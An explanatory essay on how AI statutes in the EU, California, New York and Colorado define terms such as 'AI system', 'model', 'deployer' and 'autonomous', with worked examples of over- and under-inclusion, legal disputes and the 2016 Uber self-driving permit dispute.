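# How inconsistent terminology in AI law creates loopholes and disputes

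## What a legal definition does and how it can fail

Artificial intelligence law is the set of statutes and regulations that govern how companies build, sell and use AI. Most of it is new. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and several American states have since passed narrower laws. These laws usually open with a list of definitions. The most important are the few *scope definitions*, which determine which products, companies or people the law covers.

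A law's duties apply only to products that fall inside its scope definition. A product outside the definition has none of those duties, however closely it resembles the products inside. For example, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a Denver landlord who uses software to rank rental applicants must tell them about it beforehand. Anyone the landlord turns down must get a plain-language account of the software's part in the decision within thirty days, and can ask for a human to review the decision. If the landlord instead sorted applicants by income in an ordinary spreadsheet, a rejected applicant might not notice any difference, but none of these duties would apply. The law excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning.

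(The switch controls that one law only. Colorado's discrimination statutes bind the landlord either way.)

Most laws apply only when several conditions are met. Colorado's duties begin only if the tool counts as "automated decision-making technology", its output materially influences a decision, and the decision concerns one of seven fields, such as housing, jobs, lending or health care. A gym that uses the same software as a landlord to assign places in a spin class owes nobody a notice, because spin classes aren't in one of those fields. The closing essay in a 2026 handbook of AI definitions from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, observes that these supporting terms often do the most to determine a law's reach. Arguments about what counts as "AI" get more attention, but whether a law applies to a company may depend on these other definitions.

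### The basic vocabulary

A *model* is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* is the process of running the model on enormous quantities of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. A *system* is the product people use, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. One model can be part of thousands of systems.

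Some laws sort models by the *computing power* used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, would need about four months to do that many. Such thresholds appeal to lawmakers largely because only well-funded developers can reach them. Aspen Digital describes computing thresholds in the EU as a way to catch specific major companies without naming them.

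AI laws also define the parties involved. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software firm builds a résumé screener on top of it, and a supermarket uses the screener to hire. The EU calls the laboratory the *provider* of the model, the software firm the provider of the system, and the supermarket the *deployer*. American laws mostly use *developer* where the EU uses provider. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes providers and deployers simply as developers and users, which is good enough for most purposes.

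Ordinary meaning is not a reliable guide to every term in AI law. In Colorado, "developer" also covers a company that only sells, leases or licenses a covered tool. The verb "deploy" is more confusing because its meaning varies between states. In Colorado, a supermarket that uses a covered tool on job applicants is deploying it. In California's SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the laboratory is the one deploying it. If a contract made "the deploying party" responsible for legal compliance, its readers would identify different companies depending on which state's law they had in mind.

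### Four laws and their enforcers

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts duties on high-risk ones, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It covers providers who sell into the EU wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and pushed the high-risk duties back to 2027 and 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

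In Europe, a definition can determine who enforces a rule as well as whether the rule applies. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities do so for most AI systems, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has also enforced the AI Act's bans and transparency rules for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

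SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the models trained with the most compute to publish information about them and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. A company with less revenue that trains an equally large model has duties under the act but faces no fine for neglecting them.

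Starting January 1, 2027, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does much the same for models that companies develop, deploy or operate in that state. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to collect reports and write rules. The Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

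**Colorado's law on automated decisions** binds the Denver landlord. It replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect. The Attorney General alone enforces it and must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law's January start date.

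### Covering too much, covering too little

Legislators write a scope definition for a purpose, but the wording seldom fits that purpose exactly. A definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers things that don't need to be regulated to serve the purpose, and *under-inclusive* if it leaves out things that do.

Colorado's core definition shows how easily a definition can cover too much. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. A pocket calculator would fit if a loan officer used it to add up an applicant's debts. The Colorado General Assembly evidently saw that the definition was too broad, because the next lines of the statute exclude fourteen technologies by name, including calculators, spell-checkers, firewalls and web hosting.

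Under-inclusion can be deliberate. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need more legislation. They left those models out to avoid burdening small firms. This tradeoff seems defensible, but it means the act covers a mediocre model trained with a great deal of computing power and would not cover a model trained with much less that was very good at designing pathogens.

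Redrafting doesn't solve the problem, since narrowing a definition to exclude calculators tends to exclude something that matters too. Aspen Digital found the same problem in every family of AI definitions it examined and took this as a sign that "AI" isn't a stable category. On that view, even a very well drafted definition would still cover some things it shouldn't or miss some it should.

### Loopholes and disputes

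People who complain about a badly worded law may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

Suppose a city requires a license for delivery robots weighing more than 50 kilograms. One company swaps a lighter battery into its 52-kilogram robot, which now weighs 49 and drives the same sidewalks at the same speed. Everyone agrees that the ordinance no longer covers it. This is a *loophole*, a gap between a law's wording and its purpose that lets someone escape the law. A second company's robot weighs 45 kilograms empty and 60 fully loaded. The city says it needs a license, and the company says it doesn't. This is a *dispute*, a disagreement about who the law covers. A regulator's guidance or a judge's ruling can settle the dispute, but the city needs a new ordinance to cover the first robot.

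The line between a dispute and a loophole isn't perfectly clear, since the dispute becomes a loophole if the second company wins in court. Calling something a loophole also assumes a view of the law's purpose. A company that makes its robot lighter has done what the city wanted if the city was worried about heavy robots hurting pedestrians, but it has evaded the rule if the city was worried about crowded sidewalks. It is similarly unclear whether an AI developer that keeps its training run just below a computing threshold is exploiting a loophole.

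Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is already in dispute, although it has not yet taken effect. The statute covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision. It lets the Attorney General write rules on what that phrase means, including presumptions and examples, which suggests that legislators expected disagreement. Draft rules came out on October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that several provisions went beyond the statute and urged the state to narrow its presumption of material influence. The privacy group EPIC and two allied organizations filed comments asking for stronger rules. The two sides are arguing over which tools the law will cover, and neither has yet used the wording to avoid it.

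None of the three state laws lets an ordinary member of the public sue over a breach of its main duties, so the Attorney General's reading of a definition will often determine how the law is applied in practice. SB 53 does let employees who assess or manage serious safety risks sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, and an employer might defend itself by arguing that it was never a "frontier developer."

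### One word, two meanings; two words, one thing

The troubles so far arise inside a single law. Others appear when a company has to read several laws together.

First, laws can give the same word different meanings. Suppose one state defines a "chatbot" as any program that answers people in text, while its neighbor also requires the program to remember them from one conversation to the next. A bank's text-based help program that forgets each customer when the conversation ends is a chatbot only in the first state. A compliance officer who learned the second state's definition may wrongly conclude that the program isn't a chatbot in the first state, and may not think to check because the word is familiar.

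A second problem arises when laws use different words for what looks like one thing. Suppose a state's labor act lets workers appeal a "performance rating" produced by software, and its privacy act, passed some years later, lets them see a "productivity score". A warehouse's software grades each packer from one to five. Most packers would call the grade either a rating or a score. The warehouse's lawyer will argue that legislators who chose two phrases must have meant two things, that the grade is a score, and that nobody can appeal it. Courts often presume that different words carry different meanings, which gives the argument some support.

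Words like "rating" and "score" are *near-synonyms*, which ordinary readers take to mean the same thing, though a law may give them different meanings. In AI law, Colorado regulates "consequential" decisions, while California's privacy rules on automated tools regulate "significant" ones. The two terms cover mostly the same fields, but readers can't tell from the adjectives where they differ. Colorado's list also includes insurance and essential government services, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

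### How definitions travel

Legislators seldom write definitions from scratch and usually copy them from existing texts. Aspen Digital traced the AI definitions in existing and proposed laws, mainly in the United States, and found that nearly all of them derive from four texts. The first is the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The second is a nonbinding recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, which also became the model for the EU's definition of an AI system. The third is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that Congress never passed but that other drafters continued to borrow from. The fourth is the EU AI Act, for its definition of general-purpose AI. The term "foundation model" has a different origin. Researchers at Stanford coined it in 2021, and it reached SB 53 through federal bills and executive orders.

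New York is the most complete example of one state copying another's definitions. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). To fix this, New York brought the act into line with California's in March 2026. The two laws now define "foundation model", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" in almost identical words, and even some of the legislative findings match. A developer can therefore work out once whether its model is covered and have the answer for both states. But if California's definitions draw the line in the wrong place, New York's do too.

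Copying a definition with changes causes a different problem. A drafter may leave behind the supporting terms that made it work, or alter a phrase without knowing why it was there. Aspen Digital's interviews with legislative staff suggested that this happens often. These mistakes also matter more in federal law since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can therefore rely less on regulators to clarify its wording afterwards.

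California and Colorado both use the term "automated decision-making technology" in rules that start on January 1, 2027, but they define it differently. California's definition covers only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's also covers tools that guide or assist a decision, provided they materially influence the result. An employer could use the same hiring software in Denver and Los Angeles, with the same manager reading the scores and making up her own mind, and have legal duties under the rules only in Denver.

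## "Artificial intelligence", "AI system" and "AI model"

The EU took its definition of an "AI system" from the OECD. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organizations, and found that most go back to the OECD. The OECD's experts had taken their concept of an AI system from a standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

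The OECD's 2019 recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The OECD revised this definition in November 2023. Objectives no longer had to be human-defined and could be "explicit or implicit". The list of outputs now included "content", which covers what chatbots and image generators produce. The new definition also said that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.

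Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, closely follows the revised OECD definition. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as two ways in which AI systems vary. EU legislators made them part of the test for each system by moving them into the definition, which describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

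American law kept the OECD's older wording. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a federal law on AI research, copied the OECD's 2019 sentence almost unchanged and added a second one about method. Under that second sentence, AI systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. A similar list by the OECD's experts in 2019 allowed models to be built "manually or automatically". Because the American definition omits "manually", it probably excludes software whose rules a programmer wrote by hand. State legislators copied the federal text, including in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, so the phrase "human-defined objectives" spread through American bills even after the OECD had dropped it.

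Engineers often use a different definition. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary standard from the two main international standards bodies, defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This definition doesn't require autonomy, adaptiveness or inference. A company's engineers could list a product as AI under the standard while its lawyers correctly conclude that it isn't AI under the EU Act.

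### What each part of the EU definition excludes

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Individually, six of the elements exclude almost nothing.

The term "machine-based" excludes calculations a person does by hand. The European Commission counts quantum computers as machines, and even biological systems if they can compute.

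*Varying levels of autonomy.* The European Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, but it excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. Software qualifies if a person types in the input and the software produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The law professor Paul Weitzel shows how easily software can meet this test in his 2025 article *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who opens a full-screen photograph of a dog leaves the computer to set about two million pixels, with no preference about any of them. He suggests requiring "substantial" autonomy, but admits that this is still vague.

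The phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" excludes no systems, because "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A system that learns after its release and one that never changes can both meet the definition.

The EU definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", but it is hard to think of software with neither. Weitzel considers a system that has escaped its developers' control and pursues goals nobody gave it. A law limited to "human-defined objectives" might stop applying just when people need it most. He thinks the EU wording has the same flaw, because he reads an implicit objective as one that the explicit objectives imply. This argument is less convincing, because the European Commission treats a goal as implicit if someone could deduce it from the system's behavior, and it accepts that such goals may arise from training data. A rogue system's goals would fit that description.

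In the phrase "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", the words "such as" leave the list open, and "content" covers nearly anything a computer can produce.

In Weitzel's view, every working machine meets the criterion "can influence physical or virtual environments", because a machine that never changes anything is broken.

The definition therefore relies almost entirely on *infers* to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 explains the term. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help readers interpret the Act but impose no duties. Under recital 12, the techniques that allow a system to infer are machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which software reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded. The recital excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural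 persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission adds that "infers how to generate" refers both to how developers build a system and to what it does afterwards.

Weitzel thinks the word "inference" can't separate AI from other tools. A chart that converts cups to liters derives a new fact from an old one, and so does a sundial. Recital 12 tries to exclude such tools by describing inference as something beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel responds that Alan Turing showed that a device that only reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, following a simple table of rules, can carry out any computation that a computer can. He therefore calls a large language model basic data processing in bulk, and the EU's distinction incoherent.

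The Turing argument does not show that AI is indistinguishable from other software, because programs built from the same basic operations can still differ in kind. Recital 12 also contains a usable test based on whether people wrote the rules or software derived them from data, regardless of complexity. But the recital undermines this test by including logic- and knowledge-based systems, whose rules people did write.

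### The Commission's exclusions

The European Commission lists four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- Systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimization. One example is machine learning that estimates cloud behavior for a conventional weather model.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, an ordinary spreadsheet or a dashboard of sales figures.
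- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding good answers quickly. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula.
- Simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Few people would want to regulate these programs as AI, and the law firm Linklaters thought the guidelines should at least reassure companies that much traditional software falls outside the definition. The examples are much more convincing than the reasons for excluding them. The European Commission concedes that some of this software infers, but excludes it because of its "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Article 3(1) sets no minimum capacity, and it makes adjustment after release optional. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025)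 also points out that "limited capacity" is undefined.

The Commission also considers a method's age, because long and established use can indicate that it is only basic data processing. But Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1958, and methods that are new now could meet this criterion later.

The European Commission accepts that simple predictors may technically use machine learning, but excludes them from the definition of an AI system because of their performance. The exclusion covers any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match. Read literally, it would exclude a large neural network that predicted no better than an average would. The definition therefore depends on how well software performs as well as how it works.

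The European Commission also contradicts itself. It includes "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, but excludes the chess program, which works by search. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

This has limited practical effect because the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. Weitzel argues that Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft meet the EU definition, but even if he is right, their makers would have few or no duties as a result. The definition has real consequences when a system is put to a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams or judging whether someone can repay a loan. People have used simple statistics in these fields for decades.

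### A survey of one hundred documents

Weitzel examined whether other governments had done any better. He gathered one hundred laws, national strategies and international agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, using news reports, tracking services, law-firm alerts and country-by-country searches. Eighteen came from international bodies or multi-party agreements, and fifteen from the United States, seven of them federal. He then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped words with similar meanings, so that "learning" and "adapting" count as one element.

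| Element of the definition | Documents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| What the AI runs on, such as a machine | 48 |
| AI as a "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating outputs | 42 |
| Imitating people | 36 |
| Objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A named technique, such as neural networks | 17 |
| No definition at all | 32 |

Autonomy, the most common element, is also one of the least restrictive. By Weitzel's count, a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator, and about another third have no definition. He is just as critical of the 36 documents that define AI by its likeness to people. Their definitions would cover ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and gave stock replies from a script a page and a half long, but could miss a very capable system that doesn't resemble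 a person.

The headline figures have several limitations. Many of the documents without a definition are declarations and strategies, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, that impose no duties on companies, so a vague term does little harm. Some are binding, including China's 2023 rules on generative AI, although a scope clause limits those rules to services that generate text, images and other content for the public. Weitzel meant to include only measures that governments had adopted, but his appendix also lists bills from Brazil and Canada. One person did the coding, and the calculator figure depends on reading each definition more literally than a judge probably would.

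He promises a definition of his own in the introduction, but concludes that a universal one is probably impossible because nobody can define natural intelligence or say where one piece of software stops and the next begins. Instead, he says legislators could decide, field by field, whether they would rather cover too much or too little. A law on autonomous weapons should cover too much, since missing a dangerous system would be so harmful, while a law on telemarketing should be narrow and specific. Alternatively, they could regulate something other than the AI, such as the companies, the computing infrastructure or the harm itself.

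Weitzel suggests that anyone who insists on a definition should drop "inference" and cover machine learning. This would leave out systems that run on handwritten rules, which he accepts because they have never matched the abilities of machine learning. His argument assumes that legislators want to regulate powerful AI, but the EU's high-risk rules aim to prevent harm. A crude program that wrongly refuses people welfare benefits does the same damage whether its rules were learned from data or written by a civil servant.

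### Four products

The definitions give different answers when applied to some products. The answers below come from a literal reading of each text, and no court has tested most of them.

| Product | OECD 2019 | US act of 2020 | ISO/IEC 22989 | EU AI Act | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Probably | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Logistic regression credit score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
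| Rule-based expert system | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Yes, mostly |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A spreadsheet formula might flag any rental applicant whose rent would exceed a third of their income. It makes a recommendation for a human-defined objective, which is nearly all the 2019 OECD definition of an AI system requires. The EU AI Act excludes the formula because a person wrote its rule.

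The credit score is the hardest case. *Logistic regression* is a statistical method, decades old, for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A bank feeds in the records of past borrowers, and the method finds how much weight to give each fact about them. Suppose the result is

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of income spent on debt)

and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an applicant with two missed payments who spends half of her income on debt, z is −0.4 and the probability is about 40%. The software learned the numbers −3, 0.8 and 2 from data, so the score fits recital 12's description of machine learning.

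The European Commission excludes from the definition systems that "accelerate and approximate" traditional optimization methods "such as linear or logistic regression". A bank's lawyer will read this as excluding logistic regression itself. A regulator can reply that the exclusion covers only software that speeds up such methods, as in the surrounding weather and satellite examples, and that credit scoring does not do this. The answer matters because assessing creditworthiness is on the high-risk list.

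The formula alone doesn't determine whether a bank has an AI system. A loan officer could choose −3, 0.8 and 2 from experience and type the same equation into a spreadsheet, and it would then be a rule that a person wrote. Two banks could give every applicant identical scores, but only the one that learned its weights from data would have an AI system, because the definition depends on how people build the system. One reason to define AI this way is that nobody may be able to explain a learned weight, but that reason is weak when there are only three weights.

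An *expert system* applies rules that specialists have supplied, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis." Recital 12 supports excluding such a system because people wrote all its rules, but also supports including it because it is knowledge-based. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the software combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. Under this test, a program that chains hundreds of medical rules together would be AI, but one that looks up a single answer in a table would not. The Commission's examples mostly fit this reading, but the guidelines don't state it. The American definition probably leaves out both programs, because neither builds its model by automated analysis.

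Every definition covers chatbots that run on a large language model. The 2019 texts don't mention content, but they cover these chatbots because they work by predicting the next piece of text. The EU definition leaves out customer-service chatbots that pick replies from a fixed menu.

### How practitioners classify their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues, of Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested whether people in industry can do this sorting themselves. They turned the AI Act's risk categories into an online questionnaire and recruited 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real project while at least two researchers watched over a video link. The other 67 later did so alone, while the questionnaire recorded how long they took and which help pages they opened.

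In the observed sessions, people often struggled to tell whether their project was an "AI system". They also had trouble with "safety component", a term that helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The EU's machinery rules define this term differently from the AI Act, so someone who knew the machinery definition could use the wrong one without noticing. Only half of those who answered the follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

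Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The one they mentioned most, in nine comments, was whether any of twenty other EU product laws required an outside body to assess the product. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several people misclassify their systems but give no error rate. Users opened the definitions and worked examples most often, and found links to the legal text least helpful.

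The study probably understates how hard the definition is. The researchers recruited people with AI projects, so few of them would have brought a borderline case such as a regression formula. All the participants came from one very large company, and the sessions took place before the European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025. The questionnaire also paraphrased the definition in a way that changed its scope. It asked whether a system "makes decisions with some autonomy" and infers its responses "rather than following only fixed rules". Article 3(1) doesn't require decisions, since a prediction is enough. The owner of a medical expert system would naturally answer that it follows fixed rules and conclude that the Act doesn't apply, although the Commission gives such systems as an example of AI.

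### Where the model ends and the system begins

The AI Act also regulates models, but it defines only "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and not "AI model" itself. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves. The European Commission left the boundary between models and systems out of its guidelines on AI systems. California's SB 53 adds to the confusion by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as a type of system, in wording that closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system.

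The difference between a model and a system matters because their providers have different duties. A company that provides a general-purpose model must, among other things, document how it trained the model and give information to the firms that build on it. A company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it. A firm can also take on either set of duties by changing someone else's product. Under Article 25, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Recital 97 adds that modifying or retraining a general-purpose model can produce a new model, and the firm that markets the new model may become its provider. To know which rule applies, a firm has to know whether it changed the model or another part of the system.

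Sun and colleagues examined whether existing definitions could answer that. In addition to collecting official documents, they searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word like "definition" appeared within four words of "AI model" or "AI system". They found 896 papers, of which 37 passed screening. Across both collections, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, compared with 43 for models.

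They also found that the OECD had changed what it meant by "model". In 2019, a model was a representation of the world outside the system, as a map represents a city, and other parts of the system used it to decide what to do. By 2024, it was the core component that turns inputs into outputs. The older meaning fits language models badly because they aren't obviously models of anything, especially after developers have trained them to be assistants. ISO/IEC 22989 still uses the older meaning.

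For today's neural networks, the researchers would define the model as only the trained weights and the arithmetic that applies them. Everything else in the product would be part of the system but not the model. Suppose a software firm builds a résumé screener on a licensed language model. The standing instructions to favor relevant experience, the searchable database of job descriptions, and the "temperature" setting that controls how varied the answers are would all belong to the system. Further training on old hiring decisions would change the model, even if the firm stored the new weights in a small add-on file and left the original ones unchanged.

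The scheme treats safety filters inconsistently. Sun and colleagues allow that a filter with trained weights may be part of the model, but elsewhere they assign filters to the system. Their own principle suggests a better answer. They treat trained parts as one model when they work together on a single output and are useless separately. A trained filter that can do its job without the language model would then be a second model inside the same system. The scheme also doesn't determine how much change makes a new model. The Commission's guidelines for model providers use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, but a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safety training.

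Companies don't keep the terms apart either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that are part of the product. Sun and colleagues argue that the label shouldn't matter, and that a company selling a model bundled with filters and instructions still provides a model.

A system's outer boundary is harder to identify than its inner one. Weitzel imagines an app that hires outdoor workers and uses a weather app to decide how many it needs. Hiring is a high-risk use, so if the weather app is part of the same system, high-risk duties might extend to it, even though the weather app's developer may never have heard of the hiring app. Defining a system as everything the software needs in order to work would be too broad, because for many apps that would include the internet. Almost all modern software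 uses outsiders' code and other companies' services, and no law Weitzel reviewed defines "system".

Disputes over responsibility already involve these boundaries. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built it on another company's language model and argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model. The court looked at what they had added, including their instructions to the model and how they set its safety limits, and held them responsible. Sun and colleagues note that their definitions would lead to the same result, but the court evidently did not need them, since it only had to ask what the defendants had done.

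Separating the system from the model can be harder when the complaint is about training. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added privacy notices and user controls, which changed the system. The company didn't disclose whether it had removed any personal data from the model, and there may be no practical way to take one person's data out of trained weights. OpenAI provided both the model and the service, so the authority knew whom to order. If a separate company had run the chatbot, it could have followed every instruction about the service without being able to change the model.

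## "Autonomous" and "automated" in vehicles and weapons

California's traffic law sets a much higher threshold for autonomy than the EU AI Act, which sets almost none. In California, a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself across San Francisco may not count as "autonomous" if a person has to watch it.

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines "autonomous technology" as technology with "the capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator. A vehicle with this technology built in is an autonomous vehicle. The definition excludes cars whose lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and similar aids need a person's control or monitoring. A company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and must report collisions and any time its drivers had to switch the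 technology off for safety. A company that sells cars with driver assistance needs no such permit.

### The SAE's levels

Engineers use a finer scale. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, sorts driving features into six levels in its standard J3016.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most, warns or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
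| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, in those conditions |
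| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

A feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well the car drives. The 2021 edition of the standard applies this to prototypes too, so a feature designed for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

The SAE calls systems at Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems" and advises against "autonomous" because some people use that word only for Level 5 and others for any driving automation. The SAE also objects that autonomy means self-government, whereas even a Level 5 car follows its programming and goes where its passenger tells it.

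Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an "autonomous vehicle" is one equipped with an "automated driving system", and both terms refer to Levels 3 to 5. The two adjectives do not mark different degrees of independence here.

### Uber in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began giving rides in self-driving Volvo SUVs in San Francisco. Fortune (2016) reported that customers who requested an ordinary UberX might get one of these cars. A driver and an engineer sat in the front seats to take over at construction sites, pedestrian crossings and some left turns, according to Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). Uber had no test permit, though twenty other companies did, including Google, Ford and Tesla.

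The DMV's chief counsel wrote to Uber the same day, saying that the service was illegal without a permit and threatening to seek an injunction. Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016) reprinted the letter.

Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving group, refused to comply two days later. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he quoted the statute and argued that it covered cars that could drive without human control or monitoring, but Uber's cars needed someone to monitor them at all times. He compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, which the DMV allowed on the road without a permit. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole and declined to sign up for "regulation for something we are not doing."

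That day two lawyers in the Attorney General's office, Neri and Tigno (2016), told Uber to take the cars off the road immediately or face the state in court. Uber kept them running. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. In a press release reprinted in the blog post *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (2016), the DMV invited Uber to apply for a permit and said that getting one could take less than 72 hours. Uber ended the service instead, a week after it began.

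No judge ruled on what "autonomous" meant. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit, but accepted a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator, whose job was to monitor the car, had been looking at her phone.

### The two readings

Uber's reading works if "capability" means what a car can already do safely, because its prototypes couldn't cross San Francisco without a person monitoring them.

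The reading that favors the DMV separates what a car can do from how someone is using it, since a car may be able to drive without a monitor even while it has one. The DMV's testing rules at the time supported this reading, because they covered vehicles equipped with autonomous technology, whether or not anyone had switched it on. Fortune emphasized the word "capability" in its launch-day report. The state did not make this argument in either of its letters. The DMV's counsel treated Uber's cars as autonomous and explained why permits mattered.

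The word "capability" gives the state limited help because the statute doesn't say how reliably a car must drive itself to count as autonomous. Uber's cars could surely have driven a few blocks with nobody watching, but a 2016 Tesla could also have driven itself briefly on an empty freeway. If brief, unreliable driving is enough, thousands of privately owned cars were autonomous vehicles and their makers were breaking the law. But if the car has to be safe on its own, almost no prototype qualifies.

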